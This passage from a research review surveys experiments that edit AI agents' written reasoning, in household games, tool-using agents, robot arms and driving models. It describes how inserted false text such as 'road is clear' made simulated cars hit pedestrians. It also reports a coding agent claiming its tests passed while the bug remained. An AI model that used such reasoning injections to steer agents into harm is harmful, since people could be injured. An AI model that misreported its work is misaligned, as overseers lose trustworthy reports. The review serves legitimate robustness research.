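The prompts can't easily explain the gap, because Napa and colleagues warned their models in advance, and a warning made Opus 4.5 better at detection. The content may explain some of it, since an inserted preference can sound unlike the model or claim experiences it doesn't have, such as tasting sweets, while correct reasoning about a science question has fewer such signs. Testing Napa and colleagues' four models on Wang and colleagues' preference questions would help separate the two explanations.

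Most experiments on edited reasoning have used open models and haven't warned them about the edits, so explicit recognition of the edits probably had little effect on the results. The results are more likely to have been affected by models resisting edits they didn't recognize. This resistance could also help explain why handwritten doubts had so little effect in the blackmail scenario.

Results could be quite different for the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent Claude model Wang and colleagues tested was Opus 4.6, and outsiders can no longer write reasoning into current models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers themselves track how well models detect edits to their reasoning.

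## Reasoning edits in tool-using, household and robot agents

The file-system and maze agents usually acted on reasoning that researchers had substituted, but their actions were short text commands in very simple worlds. Household, tool-using, robot and driving agents vary much more. Some follow edited text closely and others hardly at all, and much of the difference seems to come from training.

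### A household agent trained to judge actions

ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, with commands such as taking a cloth from a countertop or putting it in a cabinet. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, used it to compare Qwen3-8B with a version of the same model that they had trained to choose between actions. Their training starts from records of successful play and goes through these steps for each move:

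1. The untrained model proposes a move. If it matches the expert's, the researchers discard it.
2. The model receives both moves in random order, along with the task and the recent history.
3. The model reasons in its own words and picks one.
4. It earns a reward of 1 for the expert's move and 0.1 for any other valid move, and loses 0.5 if it leaves out the required action tags.

The model writes eight responses to each pair. If $r$ is the reward for one response, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, the training makes that response more or less likely according to

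$$\hat A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward ignores what the reasoning says, and nobody plants wrong rationales during training, so the model gets no practice at rejecting them.

For the test, Liu and colleagues took 400 new pairs and inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the non-expert move, as if the model had just written it. The model could then write only its final choice.

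| Outcome | Original Qwen3-8B | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct choice, no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct choice, wrong rationale inserted | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

One extra stage of training cut the rate of following edited reasoning by about two thirds, so training can change how often a model follows an edit.

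The drop from 81.75% to 28.25% exaggerates how much less the text influenced the trained version. The original model probably favoured many of the wrong moves already, since the training alternatives were its own proposals and the test pairs were presumably built the same way. Without any reasoning, the original chose the wrong move in at most 53.75% of cases, and the trained version in at most 19.25%. The rationale therefore added at least 28 percentage points for the original and at least 9 for the trained version. It also lowered the trained version's accuracy by 30 points compared with no reasoning, which is still a lot. The biggest change is probably that the trained version favours the right move much more strongly before any reasoning, which makes it harder for the inserted text to change its choice.

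Some of the apparent resistance may also be failure to answer properly. When given the wrong rationale, the original model chose neither the expert's move nor the one the rationale favored 16% of the time, and the trained version did so 21% of the time.

The test used the same two-option format as the training. It was also run on an earlier version of the agent, before the further training that teaches it to produce moves directly. A fair test of the finished agent would insert the wrong rationale in the middle of a game, without listing two candidates.

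### Tool-using and coding agents

In ReAct prompting, an agent is shown worked examples that alternate written thoughts with actions, and then does the same. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) replaced the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples with a stock phrase containing nothing about the task. The success rate rose from 27.6% to 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4, but fell from 44.7% to 41% for GPT-3.5 Instruct.

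Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but Claude Opus's fall from 56.6% to 30% is hard to reconcile with that. They also edited only the examples, so each agent could still write useful thoughts of its own during the game. The study gives an early reason not to assume that agents need sensible-looking thoughts, but it doesn't measure whether an agent follows edited thoughts.

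*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) inverted the first reasoning step of a question-answering agent based on GPT-4o, then let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how similar the new answer was to the original. In one run, the agent continued from an altered premise that humans do not cause global warming, and its final answer still scored 0.97 for similarity. The answer counted as unchanged in 96% of science cases, 92% of general-knowledge cases and 20% of maths and logic cases.

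These percentages may be unreliable. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports auditing 30 traces, with an overall rate of 76.7%. The rates of 96% and 92% alone would require at least 35 traces combined, so the category figures can't all come from those 30.

Khanzadeh's description of the reasoning as theater is also too strong. Khanzadeh observes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to the usual answer, and an agent that writes out a correction may well be using its reasoning. The difference between factual and maths questions does fit the earlier truncation results, in which answers to easy factual questions depended least on the written reasoning.

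*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* edits the visible reasoning, holds the evidence fixed, and measures whether that evidence supports the final answer. It also compares the results with answers given without reasoning. Because the evidence is fixed, a lucky search can't hide the effect of an edit, but the edit also can't change what the agent looks up next, which is one of the main ways it could matter. Like Project Ariadne, the paper measures answers, so it can't show how often agents' tool calls follow edited reasoning.

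*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) examined unedited runs of coding agents and found that their actions don't always match their thoughts. The thoughts can also contradict each other. For example, RepairAgent wrote that its fix had worked and all tests had passed, then wrote in the next round that the bug was still there. Anyone testing edits on such an agent would need to know how often it departs from its own unedited thoughts, because some failures to follow an edited thought would not be caused by the edit.

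### Correcting a robot in words

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Most early models wrote no reasoning. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one to write out its reasoning before outputting a movement. It wrote the task, a plan, the current subtask, a simple movement such as "move left", and the positions of its gripper and nearby objects. This raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on a set of difficult tasks with a real robot arm.

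People could also correct the robot's written reasoning. On the hardest tasks, rewriting it once per attempt based on human feedback raised success from 32% to 80%. Some of that gain came from the person's knowledge of what had gone wrong, but the robot evidently used the new text.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), Trinh, Azam and colleagues tested this more systematically in simulation, with a robot-arm model called DeepThinkVLA. They wrote a program that replaces every object name in a text with another, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 attempts per condition across ten tabletop tasks.

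| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last row is much like the swap in the file system, because the replacement is the model's own reasoning for a different prompt. It raised success on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, and it fell 38 points short. The wrong instruction apparently still had some influence, although the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning could also have lowered success. A run with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would show how much of the gain came from just removing bad text.

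The 20.8-point loss in the second row may include failures in which the robot didn't go for the wrong object, so it isn't a follow rate. Trinh and colleagues inspected five of these attempts on the stove task. In two, the altered reasoning named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed. One of these two traces included an instruction to turn the knob on the cream cheese. In the other three, the reasoning named something that wasn't there, and the robot turned on the stove. An edit probably works better when it names an object the robot can see, but five attempts are far too few to establish a rule.

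### The same robot ignoring its corrections

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with the same model. The researchers replaced its reasoning in 100 simulated attempts and kept the instruction correct. The model succeeded 86% of the time with its original reasoning, 89% with accurate reasoning, 87% with altered object names, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. None of these differences was clearly larger than chance would explain.

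The edits changed the movements. Gripper commands differed from the original run in about 19% to 27% of the edited segments, but gibberish edits changed them about as often as meaningful ones. Reversing "grasp" and "release" had no detectable effect on how close the gripper came to its target.

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. In Trinh and colleagues' main set, all ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from language. In three other sets, where the scene or the type of task reveals more about what to do, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. Averaged over all four sets, the loss was about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues' 95% interval for altered object names ran from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so the two results still conflict slightly if Karnik and colleagues' attempts came from a similar mix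 of tasks. They also made different edits and used scenes with altered textures, lighting and clutter.

Together, the two studies suggest that DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning mainly to identify the relevant object or task, and controls the gripper mostly from camera images.

Karnik and colleagues also tried correcting the reasoning as the model wrote it. They trained a separate model to estimate whether a partial trace would turn out correct. When the estimate was low, they changed the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

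$$\pi'(w \mid s) \propto \pi(w \mid s)\, e^{\beta\,(g(s,w)-\bar g)}$$

Here $s$ is the images and the reasoning so far, $w$ is a possible next token, and $\pi$ is the original model's probability. The score $g$ is the estimated log-odds of a correct trace if $w$ comes next, $\bar g$ is its average over the ten tokens, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The model was already fairly likely to write any of these tokens, so the result stays close to on-policy text.

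With these corrections, the share of accurate claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. Task success over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so they had some effect on behavior but didn't improve it overall. Handwritten text that sounds unlike the model can't explain the lack of improvement here.

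### Text that makes a car brake

The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The share of traces with accurate reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

The 300 drives were the ones where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the reference route, so a second uncorrected run might also have gone better. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because choosing the best of four complete traces left the collision rate on those drives unchanged at 15.3%.

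In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted false reasoning into Alpamayo 1.5 and two other driving models. As a check, they first put each model's own reasoning back through the same software, which changed nothing. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. Text telling it to accelerate made its planned path slightly longer at each step.

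They then put real obstacles in the simulated road while the inserted text called the road clear. Without the edit, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Crashes with "road is clear" inserted |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the center of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Text seems to influence the agent more than visual evidence does when that evidence is weak, and less when it is strong. The text's influence could be different on real roads, because the simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training images. Nguyen and colleagues think this mismatch weakened the model's vision and made the text seem more influential than it normally is.

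An agent can change its action after an edit without following what the edit says, as tests of ORION, another of the three models, show. Reasoning taken from a moment when ORION had braked shortened its planned path at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated did so at 90.4%, by 0.85 metres. The planned path therefore changed in response to the text but not to its meaning. ORION's unedited reasoning nevertheless matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did, presumably because ORION's reasoning and driving both responded to the same images.

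A version of the edit with its words shuffled would be easy to add to any of these experiments. It would show whether particular words have an effect regardless of the edit's meaning, which a neutral sentence can't show.

### How the text reaches the action

A language agent can often copy a file name or direction from its reasoning straight into its command, but a robot has to learn what movement goes with a word like "left". Models differ in how they connect the two.

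After reasoning, Zawalski and colleagues' robot writes its movement as tokens, each standing for one of 256 steps along one dimension. DeepThinkVLA produces ten movements at once from the images, instruction and reasoning. Alpamayo plans the car's path with a separate component that uses both the images and the reasoning. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning token, which might easily lose the word order.

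Training also affects how strongly a model's reasoning influences its actions. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to inserted text three to five times more strongly than an earlier version. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to make its actions match its reasoning, but they had also used more data and a stronger base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Still, it suggests that developers can raise a follow rate as well as lower it, as Liu and colleagues did for ALFWorld. DeepThinkVLA also had reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its reasoning, but it mostly ignored corrections about its grip.

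*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a human evaluation of a driving model in which better reasoning didn't consistently come with better trajectories.

Developers can also stop an agent's actions from depending on its written reasoning. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect trace, and its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to choose the action before explaining it, so editing the explanation can't change the action. These models also performed better. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot with written reasoning but leaves it out part of the time, so that the robot can later act without writing any, and an outsider then has no reasoning to edit.

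### Feedback after the edit

An agent that acts over many steps gets new information after each one, which can lead it to correct a false edit. DeepThinkVLA writes new reasoning every ten simulation steps, up to 30 times per attempt in Trinh and colleagues' main tests. They altered the text every time. If they had altered it only once, the robot would have had up to 29 more chances to write accurate reasoning from a new image. The 20.8-point loss they measured is therefore probably larger than a single edit would cause.

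A true correction should last longer, because later images will tend to match it. This may be why a single correction per attempt helped Zawalski and colleagues' robot so much. Their system can also save time by keeping the same plan for several steps, so an edit to that plan would remain until the next update.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* suggests how well feedback can repair an error. It takes successful runs in which agents looked up facts to answer questions, replaces one important tool result with a false one, and lets later tools work normally. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5% of the runs that were judged still reached the correct answer, mostly without any comment on the false result. The edit changed an observation rather than the agent's reasoning, but a later search could contradict a false thought in much the same way.

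Feedback can also come too late. In one of Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld games, the finished agent tried three times to use a spoon on a table or put it there without first walking to the table. The game replied each time that nothing had happened, and the agent then worked out its mistake and walked over. But a car that follows a false "road is clear" may hit the pedestrian before its next observation can correct it.
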